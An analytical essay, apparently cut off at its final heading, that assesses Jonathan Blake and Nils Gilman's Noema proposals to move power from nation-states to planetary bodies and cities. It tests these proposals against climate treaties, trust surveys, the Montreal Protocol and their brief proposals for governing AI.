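# Jonathan S. Blake and Nils Gilman's Noema essays on governing in the planetary age

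## The authors, the magazine and their case against the nation-state

Jonathan S. Blake, a political scientist, and Nils Gilman, a historian, argue that the nation-state is the wrong size for problems such as climate change and pandemics. A nation-state claims to govern one nation within fixed borders and is sovereign, meaning that it has final authority there and no outside body may override it without its consent. They made the case in *Governing In The Planetary Age*, which appeared on 9 March 2021 in Noema, a magazine of long essays that the Berggruen Institute publishes. They wanted national governments to pass some powers up to new planetary institutions, including one for risks from technology, and others down to cities and regions. Their book on the same theme, *Children of a Modest Star*, followed in 2024.

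### The authors and their publisher

Blake first worked on ethnic conflict and social movements, he told Karch in *Defining the Planetary with Jonathan Blake*. He joined the Berggruen Institute in early 2021 and later directed its Planetary Program. It is unclear whether the program still runs separately, because the institute's *An institute exploring the ideas we need for our changing world* now lists it among programs the institute has "incubated". Gilman wrote a history of modernization theory, the Cold War doctrine of how poor countries would develop, and used to be the institute's chief operating officer. He is now a senior adviser there, deputy editor of Noema and research director of the Futurific Institute in Basel, according to the World Health Summit's *Nils Gilman*.

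The Berggruen Institute, which has employed both men, also publishes Noema, and both have held editorial posts at the magazine. Noema's editors write that they promote no "particular set of national, economic or partisan interests", and there is no need to doubt them, but praise from within the magazine or the institute is still weak evidence of the work's merit. The magazine's summer 2021 print issue, which the institute presented in *Noema II* (2021), took the planetary as its theme and quoted the essay at length. When the book came out, Nathan Gardels, Noema's editor-in-chief and a co-founder of the institute, called it "paradigm-shifting" in *The Third Great Decentering*.

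Sluga, Dalby and colleagues (2025), in *Roundtable XXVI-24*, reviewed the book for the scholarly network H-Diplo. In the introduction, the historian Glenda Sluga writes that think tanks have long served philanthropists who wanted to intervene in global governance, and she mentions the Rockefellers, Ford, Carnegie and the Aspen Institute. Their prominence in the last century reflected the economic and political dominance of the United States. The Berggruen Institute, she says, has gained prominence partly by hiring academics away from universities short of money. She adds that Blake and Gilman are less interested in the place of capitalism than in the nation-state. This background helps explain why a proposal to curtail sovereignty, a kind of idea that usually circulates among specialists, drew a large audience to the institute's Planetary Summit in a Venetian palazzo in November 2024, though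 it has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

The March 2021 essay is the only one that Blake and Gilman wrote together for Noema. That June, Gilman interviewed the anthropologist Tobias Rees, who ran another of the institute's programs, in *Planetary Politics From Inside The Prison-House Of Language*. Rees called Gilman's position "neo-institutionalism," the view that existing institutions govern only human affairs and that new ones must govern the biosphere as well. Gilman and Blake also interviewed the social scientist Craig Calhoun in 2021, in *In Pursuit Of Post-National Politics*. By the spring of 2022, Noema had published Gilman and Blake's conversation with the philosopher Achille Mbembe, *How To Develop A Planetary Consciousness*, and Webb and Gilman's conversation with the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, *The Planet Is A Political Orphan*.

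Blake then published two essays alone. The first (17 May 2022) is about the messianic hope that a person or a technology will deliver people from their troubles, and the second (30 July 2024) starts from the hidden infrastructure of oil production. His Noema author page, *Jonathan Blake*, lists only these two and the joint essay. It omits the interviews, including a later one, *How To Govern The World Without World Government*, in which Gilman and Blake debated the Brazilian philosopher Roberto Mangabeira Unger about his 2022 book on that theme. Calhoun and Unger both defend the nation-state, and their interviews, published in Blake and Gilman's own magazine, contain some of the best objections to the joint essay.

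### The planetary and the global

Blake and Gilman base their case on a distinction between two ways of describing the Earth. "The global" covers human activity across it, namely the movement of goods, money, ideas and migrants. "The planetary" covers issues and processes that span the Earth and can be described without putting humans at the centre. They draw here on Chakrabarty, who sees the planet as a condition of human existence and yet indifferent to it. In his conversation with Webb and Gilman, he traced the global, an idea he described as political from its inception, to the social sciences and the planetary to Earth System Science. That field studies oceans, ice, air and life as one system, including events as remote as the rise of oxygen 2.3 billion years ago.

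Chakrabarty's main example is carbon dioxide. It warms the planet equally whether it is emitted in America or Russia, so climate scientists can give humanity a single carbon budget and calendar. Governments then negotiate separate timetables. Chakrabarty recalled a 2016 conference in Rwanda on air conditioners, where India fought to join the countries that could cut back most slowly. Indian cities were growing dangerously hot, and even poor families were buying air conditioners.

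The coronavirus pandemic illustrates both ideas. The virus travelled from Wuhan to Europe and North America within three weeks, whereas the Black Death took eight years to get from Kyrgyzstan to Crimea. That speed is part of the history of globalization, but Blake and Gilman insist in *Introduction for Children of a Modest Star* that the pandemic was also an event in biological history. In *The Planetary*, the speech that opened the Venice summit, Gilman added that lockdowns grounded flights and closed factories, which made greenhouse gas emissions plunge, so a microbe indirectly changed the chemistry of the atmosphere.

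Blake described the political implication to Calhoun: "You can't sign a binding agreement with a gas or threaten a virus." That is true, but it proves less than it seems to, because the surplus carbon dioxide comes from power stations, vehicles and farms, and one can sign agreements with their owners. Chakrabarty's view of politics also fits awkwardly with the authors' case. He told Webb and Gilman that politics is for humans alone, that it is "a problem of the many", and that the planet as such does not lend itself to it. The distinction establishes that some problems cross borders. The authors need their diagnosis of the nation-state to address whether agreements between governments can handle such problems.

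### The diagnosis

Blake and Gilman do not number their steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some of the gravest problems have causes that span the planet.
2. The effects of those problems differ from one locality to the next.
3. A nation-state is too small to control the causes and too large to manage the effects.
4. Nation-states therefore govern these problems badly.
5. People who see their state fail stop regarding it as legitimate.

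Few would dispute the first two claims. On size, Blake and Gilman borrow the sociologist Daniel Bell's 1977 remark that the national state is too small for life's big problems and too big for its small ones. No state can halt climate change alone, and the Paris accord relies on voluntary compliance. The effects of climate change also vary by place, so Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis need quite different adaptation policies. They say each has more in common with a foreign city (Cape Town, Dhaka and Moscow respectively) than with the other two, yet national governments coordinate only places within their own borders.

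The part of this argument about causes is the stronger, but it has a well-known counter-example in the agreement that protects the ozone layer. Simon Dalby, a scholar of environmental security who reviewed the book alongside Sluga and colleagues, counts the agreement as a notable success. He thinks it supports Blake and Gilman's case because it regulates practices rather than territories. But it is also a treaty among sovereign states, the kind of arrangement they consider inadequate.

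The claim that nation-states are too large for local effects is weaker. A national government can pay for sea walls in Miami and something else in Minneapolis, and Blake and Gilman concede that many countries have been handing power to local authorities for decades. In conversation with Gilman and Blake, Calhoun raised a deeper difficulty, which is that "the" nation-state is not a particular scale. China and a small African republic are both nation-states, but they differ enormously in what they can do. Gilman granted in the same conversation that economic matters do seem best governed nationally, because only nation-states have built the solidarity that redistribution needs.

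The pandemic is the authors' favourite evidence that national government fails. In his Venice speech, Gilman said that policy-makers everywhere "retreated to the national", almost always without stopping the infections, and that vaccines developed "at warp speed" finally bent the curve. But a nation-state had a large role in that remedy, since the United States government financed several of those vaccines through Operation Warp Speed, which Gilman's phrase recalls.

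### A recent form of state

Blake and Gilman use history to answer the objection that, even if nation-states do badly, there is no alternative. As late as the 1940s, they write, up to half of humanity lived in colonies, protectorates, mandates and other arrangements, and few observers expected the nation-state to become universal. They illustrate this with the United Nations building, whose designers allowed for 70 member states in the General Assembly hall when there were 57. Membership passed 70 three years after the building opened in 1952 and had reached 147 by 1976.

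Other records are consistent with this account. UN News' *From misplaced emblem in London to iconic hall* (2016) reports that delegations from 51 states attended the first session in January 1946. According to the United Nations' *UN Headquarters* (2025), the architects presented their final design on 21 May 1947, the same year the essay gives. The United Nations' *General Assembly* gives the present membership as 193.

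These numbers show that the nation-state spread late and fast. They slightly overstate how many states were new, since Italy, Japan and Switzerland had been states long before they joined the UN in 1955, 1956 and 2002. The numbers alone also cannot show that the nation-state is contingent, meaning that events might have gone otherwise. That requires alternatives that people seriously pursued, and Blake and Gilman give two. Many colonies in Africa and the Caribbean at first cared less about independence than about inclusion in the welfare states that their European rulers were building at home. Their leaders demanded independence once Europe refused.

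The other alternative was world federalism, a movement to prevent another world war by pooling sovereignty under one world government. Blake and Gilman list Einstein, Camus, Churchill, Gandhi, Nehru and Martin Luther King Jr. among those who backed the idea "at one time or another". A committee at the University of Chicago drafted a world constitution and declared in 1948 that "the age of nations must end".

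Mbembe fully accepts the conclusion for Africa, where he says the nation-state arrived recently, amid the ruins of many older forms of rule, and is not guaranteed to last. Dalby also agrees that the end of empire need not have produced a world of territorial states. Sluga is less enthusiastic and calls the book's version of this history "not uncontestable", but doesn't say which part she would contest.

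Blake and Gilman's argument that the nation-state is contingent seems sound, but it supports their case less than they want. Contingent arrangements can still be hard to change, as reformers of English spelling have found. Blake and Gilman themselves attribute federalism's defeat partly to the Cold War, rich countries' fear of redistribution, and politicians in the colonies who wanted sovereignty of their own. Those politicians' successors now govern most of the UN's members and have good reason to keep that sovereignty. Unger told Gilman and Blake that humanity "massively rejects" any move toward a world state, and although he gave no figures, the burden of proof is hardly on him.

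Instead of a federation, the world got institutions such as the UN and the World Health Organization, which answer to their member governments. Blake and Gilman suggest that a cynic might say the federalists' world state exists after all: "it's just a failed state." The line is clever but imprecise, because a failed state has lost control of its territory and these bodies never had any control to lose, as Blake and Gilman admit when they call the arrangement "born crippled". The underlying complaint is fair. Dalby gives the example of the World Health Organization, whose deference to governments during the COVID-19 pandemic hampered its investigations and the coordination of health measures. Foreign Exchanges' *The Problem of International Anarchy*, a 2021 reply to the essay, traces the weakness of international organizations to governments that refuse to surrender sovereign powers. Blake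 and Gilman would agree, but the same refusal is also an obstacle to anything stronger.

### Has failure cost the nation-state its legitimacy?

Blake and Gilman end their diagnosis by asserting, without citing data, that one conviction, "My nation-state has failed me," lies behind recent political upheavals from the United States and Europe to Latin America and South Asia.

The best recent figures on trust in government come from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, which surveyed people in 33 of its member countries in 2025. In the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), 40% report high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% report low trust or none. Trust in local government tends to be significantly higher. The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service asked Americans the same question in 2026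 for *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*, and only 27% said they trusted the federal government.

So far this supports the authors' case, and the local figure supports their wish to move power downward. The rest of the survey supports them less. People also trust the police, the courts and the civil service more than the national government, and in many countries those are arms of the same nation-state. That pattern looks like dissatisfaction with the politicians in charge, not a loss of faith in the state itself. Nor is trust collapsing, since the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that it fell between 2021 and 2023 and then held steady on average.

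The causal claim, that people distrust their governments because those governments cannot manage planetary problems, is harder still to support. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) offers some evidence for it, finding that long time horizons and uncertain outcomes leave policy especially open to scepticism. But it also says that using evidence better and being more responsive should win back trust, and a national government can attempt both without giving up any sovereignty. Trust is closely associated with a more ordinary concern, whether people feel they have a say. In the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), only 31% of respondents believe that people like them do. These surveys show association, not cause, and no South Asian country belongs to the OECD, so the essay's worldwide claim remains largely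 untested.

Distrust also doesn't necessarily turn people against the nation-state. Blake and Gilman note that neo-nationalists respond to the failures of global bodies by demanding more sovereignty, and such voters are presumably among the distrustful. Calhoun said of the EU, the one large experiment in government above the nation-state, "Nation-states have enough legitimacy problems, but the EU has more." He said that hardly any Europeans outside a professional elite think of themselves as citizens of Europe, and that they rarely debate its politics.

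## The 2021 proposal: binding planetary bodies and stronger local government

Blake and Gilman consider the nation-state the wrong size, so they propose governments of several sizes, each doing only the work that suits it. They decide which powers should move up from the nation-state and which should move down using the old principle of subsidiarity, which assigns each decision to the smallest-scale institution able to handle it.

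### Subsidiarity

Subsidiarity began among Calvinists, including Johannes Althusius, a German jurist who published his main work in 1603. He wanted local communities to run whatever they could and pass only the rest to higher authorities. Catholic thinkers later gave the principle most of its influence. In a 1931 encyclical, Pope Pius XI proposed rebuilding society on subsidiarity and solidarity, as an alternative to both communism and unrestrained capitalism.

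Blake and Gilman take their wording from the political theorists Andrew Arato and Jean Cohen, who want people to deal with social and political issues "at the most immediate level consistent with their most adequate resolution." "Most immediate" favours the town hall, but "most adequate" favours whichever level does the job best. Read literally, the phrase gives the schools to a ministry if it would run them even slightly better than the town. The usual versions of the subsidiarity principle require only that the smaller body be able to do the job. Blake and Gilman probably meant this weaker test, since they want to send down as many functions as possible. They adopted it outright in their 2024 Aeon essay *Governing for the planet*, writing that a larger institution should stay out of a task unless a smaller one cannot do it.

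The 2021 essay then assigns planetary problems to planetary institutions and local problems to local ones. This is close to a tautology, and it doesn't settle hard cases like climate change, which is both planetary and local. For those, the rule has to assign tasks rather than whole problems, as Blake and Gilman did for cutting emissions in 2024. No city or country can cap the world's emissions, so a planetary body would decide how much carbon the world may emit each year. National governments would decide who within their country bears the cost. Local governments would decide how to make the cuts, and could cut more than their share but not less.

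The example makes the principle much clearer but leaves out a step. Before any national government can share out its part of the carbon budget, someone has to divide the budget among countries. Blake and Gilman write that nation-states would "receive" their mandates, so presumably the planetary body would do this. It would then be deciding, on an enormous scale, which countries gain and which lose, yet in the same essay they call the nation-state the only institution that has ever achieved meaningful redistribution.

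### The planetary tier

Blake and Gilman propose four planetary institutions. The climate body would go beyond the Paris accord, the biodiversity body beyond the UN Environment Programme, and the health body beyond the World Health Organization, especially in syndromic surveillance. Syndromic surveillance means watching for clusters of symptoms, such as a rush of fevers in emergency rooms, before laboratories have identified a disease. The fourth body, for risks from technology, would be "wholly new".

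Blake and Gilman do not explain who would appoint the officials, how those officials would vote or where the money would come from. Those omissions are forgivable in a magazine essay, but without these details, much of the proposal depends on the word "binding".

Blake and Gilman say that the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Health Organization work "on a voluntarist basis", whereas a planetary institution could oblige governments to comply. They also note that the existing bodies represent member governments and do not answer directly to citizens. They imply that the new institutions would, although they propose no election or assembly for the purpose. By 2024 they had shifted the emphasis and wanted planetary institutions to be more directly accountable "to the interests of the planet as a whole". This differs from accountability to citizens because the planet cannot dismiss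 officials.

An institution can also bind governments without being independent of them. The UN Security Council is, as Blake and Gilman note, a member-state institution, yet the UN Charter obliges every UN member to carry out its decisions. Its main weakness is the veto that five powerful governments hold. European Union members are likewise bound by laws they voted against. A reader persuaded by Blake and Gilman that the Paris accord is too weak might therefore want a stricter treaty rather than a new kind of institution.

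Blake and Gilman do not want a world state. Each body would have authority over only one planetary problem, so the climate body could not run the world's schools or decide its wars. This limit only partly answers the fear of a single all-powerful government. Almost everything people do emits some carbon, so a body that can cap emissions will have a say in farming, heating, steel and flying.

Nation-states would keep "an important role", though a "much diminished" one. Blake and Gilman give two examples, overseeing military matters and distributing economic goods, and leave open who would control courts, police and migration. The military example, though brief, is important because if armies stay national, a planetary institution has no force of its own and must rely on governments to carry out orders they dislike.

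### Cities and their networks

The case for moving power down to local governments is more familiar. Blake and Gilman argue that local leaders know local conditions and can change course quickly, and that citizens can take part in decisions instead of "fulminating at remote and unresponsive bureaucrats". They expect local control to bring better results and more legitimacy.

Blake and Gilman's wish to connect local governments across borders is less usual, and it is the purpose of their city pairs. They match Los Angeles with Cape Town, Miami with Dhaka and Minneapolis with Moscow without spelling out what each pair shares, but drought, flooding and hard winters, respectively, are reasonable guesses. They want networks of such peers to learn from each other and pool resources. Their model is C40, through which the mayors of almost 100 large cities share methods of dealing with climate change.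 They also mention city networks on subjects from social housing to political polarization, and say that these have begun to link up with the UN and the OECD.

Blake and Gilman are most confident in assigning climate adaptation to local government, so it is a good test of subsidiarity, their rule that each task belongs to the smallest institution able to handle it. Miami can change its building codes, raise its roads and install pumps, and under subsidiarity those jobs belong to the city or the county. But when a project costs more than local taxpayers can afford, the smallest institution able to fund it is the state or federal government. Blake and Gilman already leave the distribution of economic goods to the nation-state.

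Dhaka is a harder case. Much of the water that floods Bangladesh comes down rivers that rise in other countries, so part of the city's protection depends on an agreement among the countries of the river basin. A basin is larger than a nation and far smaller than the planet, and it has no obvious place in a scheme of three levels. (Blake and Gilman did say in 2024 that they used three levels only to simplify.)

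Under subsidiarity, adaptation thus belongs to several levels at once. That is how the principle is supposed to work, but it counts against the essay's claim that nation-states are "not the right institution" for adaptation. Miami and Dhaka may well have things to teach each other, but Miami can ask the United States Treasury for money and Dhaka can't, and sharing good practice can't replace that money.

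C40's effect is uncertain. Blake and Gilman called it a good example in 2021 and a success in 2024, but neither essay gives figures for emissions cut or people protected. Raw figures would be hard to interpret anyway. Mayors choose to join, and those who do are probably keener on climate policy, so a member city that cuts its emissions might have done so regardless. Without a comparison to similar cities outside the network, C40 is evidence that cities will cooperate across borders, but not that their cooperation changes much. C40 is also voluntary, and Blake and Gilman find voluntary cooperation inadequate among nation-states.

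### Does a planetary problem need a planetary authority?

The argument for moving power up is that climate change spans the Earth and no nation-state can control it alone, so a planetary institution must have authority over it. The conclusion does not follow, because nation-states might control the problem together. The argument also needs the premise that states cannot coordinate well enough without an authority above them. In 2024 Blake and Gilman came close to asserting this in general terms when they denied that the existing architecture of global governance can address planetary problems.

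The ozone agreement shows that this is false as a general claim. Blake and Gilman's own list of planetary problems includes ozone depletion, which has the structure they describe, since the chemicals that cause it do the same damage wherever people release them. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments committed to phasing out these chemicals, which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. They restricted trade in them with countries that didn't join, which made staying out costly, and rich countries soon set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. Every member of the UN has since joined, production of the main chemicals has almost ceased, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover during this century.

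The protocol's members have even used the treaty for some work on climate. At the 2016 conference in Rwanda, where India held out for a slow timetable on air conditioners, the members agreed to cut a family of coolants that warm the planet. They reached that agreement by allowing countries different timetables.

Blake and Gilman could reply that ozone was an easy problem, because a small number of companies made the chemicals and substitutes soon appeared at a tolerable price. Fossil fuels, by contrast, account for over 70% of global emissions, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), and whole economies run on them. This difference is a fair reason not to expect a climate treaty to repeat the ozone treaty's success. But it doesn't favour a planetary authority, because a government that refuses expensive cuts in a treaty has the same reason to refuse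 to create a body that could impose them.

Blake and Gilman's best reply is probably to point to the Montreal Protocol's voting rule. Once a chemical is on the controlled list, members who fail to reach consensus can tighten its timetable by a two-thirds vote, and the new timetable binds those who voted against it. The best-known success of cooperation between states therefore includes a small amount of what Blake and Gilman want, binding authority over one subject. This fits Dalby's view that the protocol helps their case. But governments consented to the voting rule, cast the votes, and may leave the protocol after giving notice. The ozone record is therefore good evidence for treaties with some majority voting, but much weaker evidence for institutions that do not answer to governments at all.

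The work of Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, raises a different difficulty. She studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and found that the people who used them often made and enforced their own rules without waiting for a higher authority. She called an arrangement with many independent centres of decision-making "polycentric" and recommended it for climate change. She argued that cities, companies and national governments should start at once, partly because many measures benefit those who take them, through cleaner air or lower fuel bills.

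Blake and Gilman cite Ostrom in support of their proposal. She criticised policymakers who think that only the global scale matters, and they say their design meets that criticism. Like her, they do want action at large, medium and small scales. But in their example one body fixes the quantity of emissions and the levels below carry out its decision, while Ostrom's centres act on their own judgement and need nobody to assign them a share. Blake and Gilman could answer that local benefits run out before emissions have fallen far enough. A city gains from the first cuts to its traffic fumes, but the last and most expensive cuts mainly help people elsewhere. Ostrom did not claim that local efforts alone would be enough, so the disagreement is about what should supplement them, and it depends largely on how well voluntary cooperation between governments has worked.

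### The Paris accord since 2021

The 2015 Paris accord requires governments to submit pledges, but they choose what to promise and face no penalty for falling short. Blake and Gilman called this "a recipe for insufficient action at best." Their essay appeared at a hopeful moment, less than three weeks after the United States rejoined the accord on 19 February 2021.

The United States has since left the Paris Agreement again, with effect from 27 January 2026, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. It is the only country to have quit the agreement, and Carbon Brief's *US leaves Paris* lists Iran, Libya and Yemen as the only others outside it. President Trump's administration has also given notice that the country will leave the agreement's parent treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the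 United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Any party may leave the treaty on a year's notice, but Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* reports that no other country had announced plans to do so when the administration announced its own.

The pledges of the remaining countries are weak. In October 2026 the UN's climate office added up the pledges of 154 countries and found that global emissions would fall 6% by 2035, according to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60% from 2019 levels, and staying below 2°C would take 37%. The UN Environment Programme, which measures from 2025 and allows for a temporary breach of 1.5°C, expects a cut of 11–15% if governments keep their pledges, against the 45% required, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).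 The two sets of figures are not comparable, but in both the pledged cuts are at most a third of what is needed.

This strongly supports Blake and Gilman's verdict on Paris. The American exit accounts for little of the shortfall. Climate Action Tracker, a project that assesses governments' climate policies, finds that removing the American targets adds 0.06–0.07°C to the warming it projects for 2100. Broken near-term promises also account for little of it. Current policies lead to 2.7°C of warming, and meeting all targets for 2030 and 2035 would lower that only to 2.6°C. Only the more distant promises, such as reaching net zero emissions by mid-century, would make a large difference. If governments kept all of those too, warming would be 1.9°C.

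A planetary institution that only held governments to their present targets for the next decade would therefore achieve very little. It would have to set the targets itself, as the climate body does in Blake and Gilman's 2024 example, and impose cuts that governments have declined to offer. That is much more ambitious than enforcing what governments have already agreed to, which is what making the accord "binding" suggests.

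Defenders of the accord point to the fall in projected warming. Negotiators at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, made this argument in a draft of the closing decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). They wrote that some projections before Paris had warming above 4°C, and that full implementation of national plans would now bring it to around 2.6°C. That would be a great achievement for a voluntary system, but the comparison is generous because it sets the higher of the old projections against promises that governments have yet to keep. Cheaper solar and wind power would also have brought some of the improvement without any treaty. Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years, nearly the whole period since the essay appeared.

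COP31 ended without agreement on its main pact. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several countries especially exposed to climate change rejected a text that had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Blake and Gilman could fairly cite this as another failure of diplomacy between sovereign states. But the governments that refused wanted a stronger text, and a planetary body that decided by majority might have adopted the weaker one. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries signed up to a goal of getting 35% of the energy they use from electricity by 2035, a voluntary coalition of the kind Ostrom recommended.

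Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, describes how the United States government stayed away from the conference while American governors and members of Congress came in large numbers. The environment minister of the Marshall Islands told reporters that "state and local decisions can make a major difference", which is what Blake and Gilman would hope to hear. The minister also said that his country looks to the United States for leadership. The visiting Americans promised that their country would rejoin the Paris accord, which only the national government can do.

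## What the Noema essays say about technology, 2021 to 2024

Blake and Gilman wrote very little about technology in 2021. After naming planetary bodies for climate, health and biodiversity, they ask for "a wholly new planetary institution to deal with tech-related risks" but do not explain what it would do or what powers it would have. Near the end, after warnings about pathogens and the Earth's physical limits, they add that new technologies, "particularly artificial intelligence, might also reach a point beyond human control." They present this as one more reason to think that humans cannot master the planet.

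### A body for "tech-related risks"

"Wholly new" is a little overstated, since by 2021 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had spent more than sixty years on the risks of one technology. The breadth of "tech-related" is a bigger problem. Each of Blake and Gilman's institutions would deal with a single problem, but reactors, engineered viruses and AI call for different experts and different rules. A single body with binding power over all of them would reach into most of modern industry. Blake and Gilman's own principle suggests creating several narrow bodies instead, perhaps including one for AI.

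AI would also have to count as planetary. It crosses borders, since people in Lagos use models that companies trained in California. But the planetary is supposed to be something we can describe without putting humans at the centre, and people build AI deliberately, in particular buildings, under particular laws. An AI system's origin, unlike carbon dioxide's, matters a good deal, because the company that runs the system can usually alter it or switch it off, and a government can order the company to do so.

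Blake and Gilman have not settled how to classify digital things. Their 2024 Aeon essay lists data among the things that move in globalization, but Blake told Karch that data belongs "to some extent" with the carbon and viruses that circulate outside human intentions. He also counted the technosphere, meaning everything humans have made, as a planetary force, and mentioned estimates that it now outweighs all living things. However, weight is a poor test of what needs planetary governance, because most of the technosphere is concrete, gravel and similar materials that nobody wants a planetary institution to govern.

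In *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health*, Creutzig, Denton and Hine (2026) argue instead for governing AI as a global commons. A commons is usually a shared resource that is hard to keep people from using, like the atmosphere. Companies own the leading AI models and charge for access, so the term suits AI itself less well than the harms it might spread.

An AI beyond human control, the case Blake and Gilman mention, would be different because it would no longer carry out anyone's intentions. It would fit the definition of the planetary about as well as a virus does. But an institution could do little once such a system had escaped, so it would have to act while the system was still a product in a company's data centre and subject to national law. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems. If the US and Chinese governments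 could contain the risk together, a treaty would be preferable to a planetary institution under the principle of subsidiarity. If other developers soon catch up and publish their models for anyone to copy, two governments will not be enough. The case for a planetary body therefore depends heavily on how fast dangerous capabilities spread, which Blake and Gilman do not discuss.

### What became of the idea

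The technology body had become less prominent by 2024. *Children of a Modest Star* opens with a long list of planetary challenges, from climate change to space junk and oceanic plastics, that ends with "maybe even emerging technologies with terraforming potential, like bioengineering and artificial intelligence." Terraforming means remaking a planet's environment, so AI now qualifies, if at all, because it might physically change the Earth. The list no longer includes the risk of losing control of AI. Blake and Gilman then propose separate institutions, "one for the climate, one for pandemics, one for biodiversity, and so on," without naming the technology body, which came fourth in 2021. The Aeon essay's shorter list of planetary problems keeps "anthropogenic genetic disruptions" but omits AI.

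None of this withdraws the idea, but Blake and Gilman have done little to develop it. In their reply to reviewers in the roundtable by Sluga and colleagues, they granted that they "could have said more" about digital platforms. They also predicted that "technological mechanisms of control" would play a growing part in planetary governance. That prediction treats technology as a means of governing and leaves open who would govern the technology. In Blake and Schulz-Forberg (2026), *Rethinking Global Governance with the Planetary Compendium*, Blake mentions AI only as one of the pressures on democracy, along with inequality and social media.

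Gilman was more forthcoming in an interview with Thomas Roueché for the magazine Tank after the Venice summit. He imagined a future in which AI works out how to "zap zoonotic viruses" and another invention removes carbon from the air. In that case, he said, "my ideas will be doomed for the dustbin of history." He expects existing institutions to fail first, and a far deadlier pandemic to come, perhaps sooner if someone engineers the virus. An engineered virus is the kind of risk the 2021 body was meant to address, although a pandemic agency could presumably handle it too.

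The closest thing to a design is Blake's praise of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). When Karch asked how a planetary institution could enforce its decisions without an army, Blake pointed to the agency's inspectors, who tag nuclear material and run cameras in nuclear facilities around the clock. In 2025, he and Gilman also wrote a case study of the agency as a model for "proto-planetary governance". They did not apply this model to AI, but three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had already proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in the spring of 2023 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

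The comparison has some merit, because training the largest models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, and inspectors could count the chips much as they count centrifuges. A finished model is harder to track than uranium, since anyone who obtains the file can copy it. The IAEA's record is also less encouraging than Blake suggests. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency could report the breach to the UN Security Council but could not stop it. Its members are states and its inspectors need governments' consent, which makes it the sort of body that Blake and Gilman elsewhere consider too weak.

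AI governance in late 2026 falls well short of what Blake and Gilman asked for in 2021. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Blake and Gilman criticized the same reliance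 on voluntary commitments in climate policy, and governments have the same reasons to refuse anything stronger on AI.

### Waiting for a technological messiah

Blake's two solo essays discuss what people should expect from technology, rather than the technology body. In *A Messiah Won't Save Us* (2022), Blake defines political messianism as thinking "premised on the expectation of external solutions for our problems." He draws on Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish messianism, who observed that such hopes can drive people to reckless revolution or leave them waiting passively for redemption. Blake worries more about the waiting, and his main example is climate policy.

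Blake's argument about carbon removal is well supported. The Paris accord aims to balance emissions with removals, and the scientific pathways to moderate warming assume removal on a vast scale. Blake cites an estimate that people would have to create a carbon sink as large as all the world's oceans. The oceans absorb roughly 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Newer methods, such as machines that filter the gas from the air, remove about 1.3 million tonnes a year, according to the 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*. Blake objects to governments that delay cutting emissions because they count on technology they don't yet have. He doesn't want to abandon the research, since he accepts that long shots "can be part of our toolkit".

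Blake's example of messianic rashness is solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reducing the sunlight that reaches it. Supporters estimate that it would cost only $2 billion a year, and Blake complains that it would demand no real sacrifice from the public or the powerful. He could have made more of the price, because dozens of governments could afford it and any one of them might change the whole world's climate without asking the others. Few technologies seem to offer a stronger argument for the planetary body he and Gilman had called for a year earlier, yet Blake does not mention that body.

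Gilman did see the political significance of geoengineering. In his Venice speech, he described Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*, in which a heatwave kills tens of millions of people in India. The Indian government then starts cooling the planet on its own, which alarms the rest of the world enough to make planetary cooperation thinkable.

Blake's argument about COVID-19 vaccines is less convincing. He calls the vaccines "miraculous" but thinks Americans put too much faith in them and neglected testing, contact tracing and sick leave. He adds that politics led many people to refuse the vaccines and stopped rich countries from sharing them.

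The best reply is the number of lives the vaccines saved. Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modelled the epidemic in 185 countries and estimated that vaccines averted 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths that year. The estimate rises to 19.8 million when based on excess deaths, which include COVID-19 deaths that governments never recorded as such. These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, and Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) put the total at only about 2.5 million for 2020 to 2024. Even the lower estimate is a great many lives saved by what Gilman, in his Venice speech, approvingly called a "technological fix".

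Faith in vaccines also cannot explain the early American failures, because the United States bungled testing in the first months of 2020, before any vaccine existed. Vaccines do not fit Blake's definition of a messiah very well either. Governments helped finance them, ordered doses before anyone knew whether they would work, and organised the distribution, rather than waiting for outside rescue.

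The same modelling does support Blake's broader conclusion that "technologies don't fix anything on their own" and need policies and movements behind them. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines would have averted 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each country had met the target of vaccinating a fifth of its people. The vaccines existed, but those countries had too few doses or could not deliver them. Vaccines would have supported his argument better as an example of success than as a false messiah.

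### Planetary sapience and MethaneSAT

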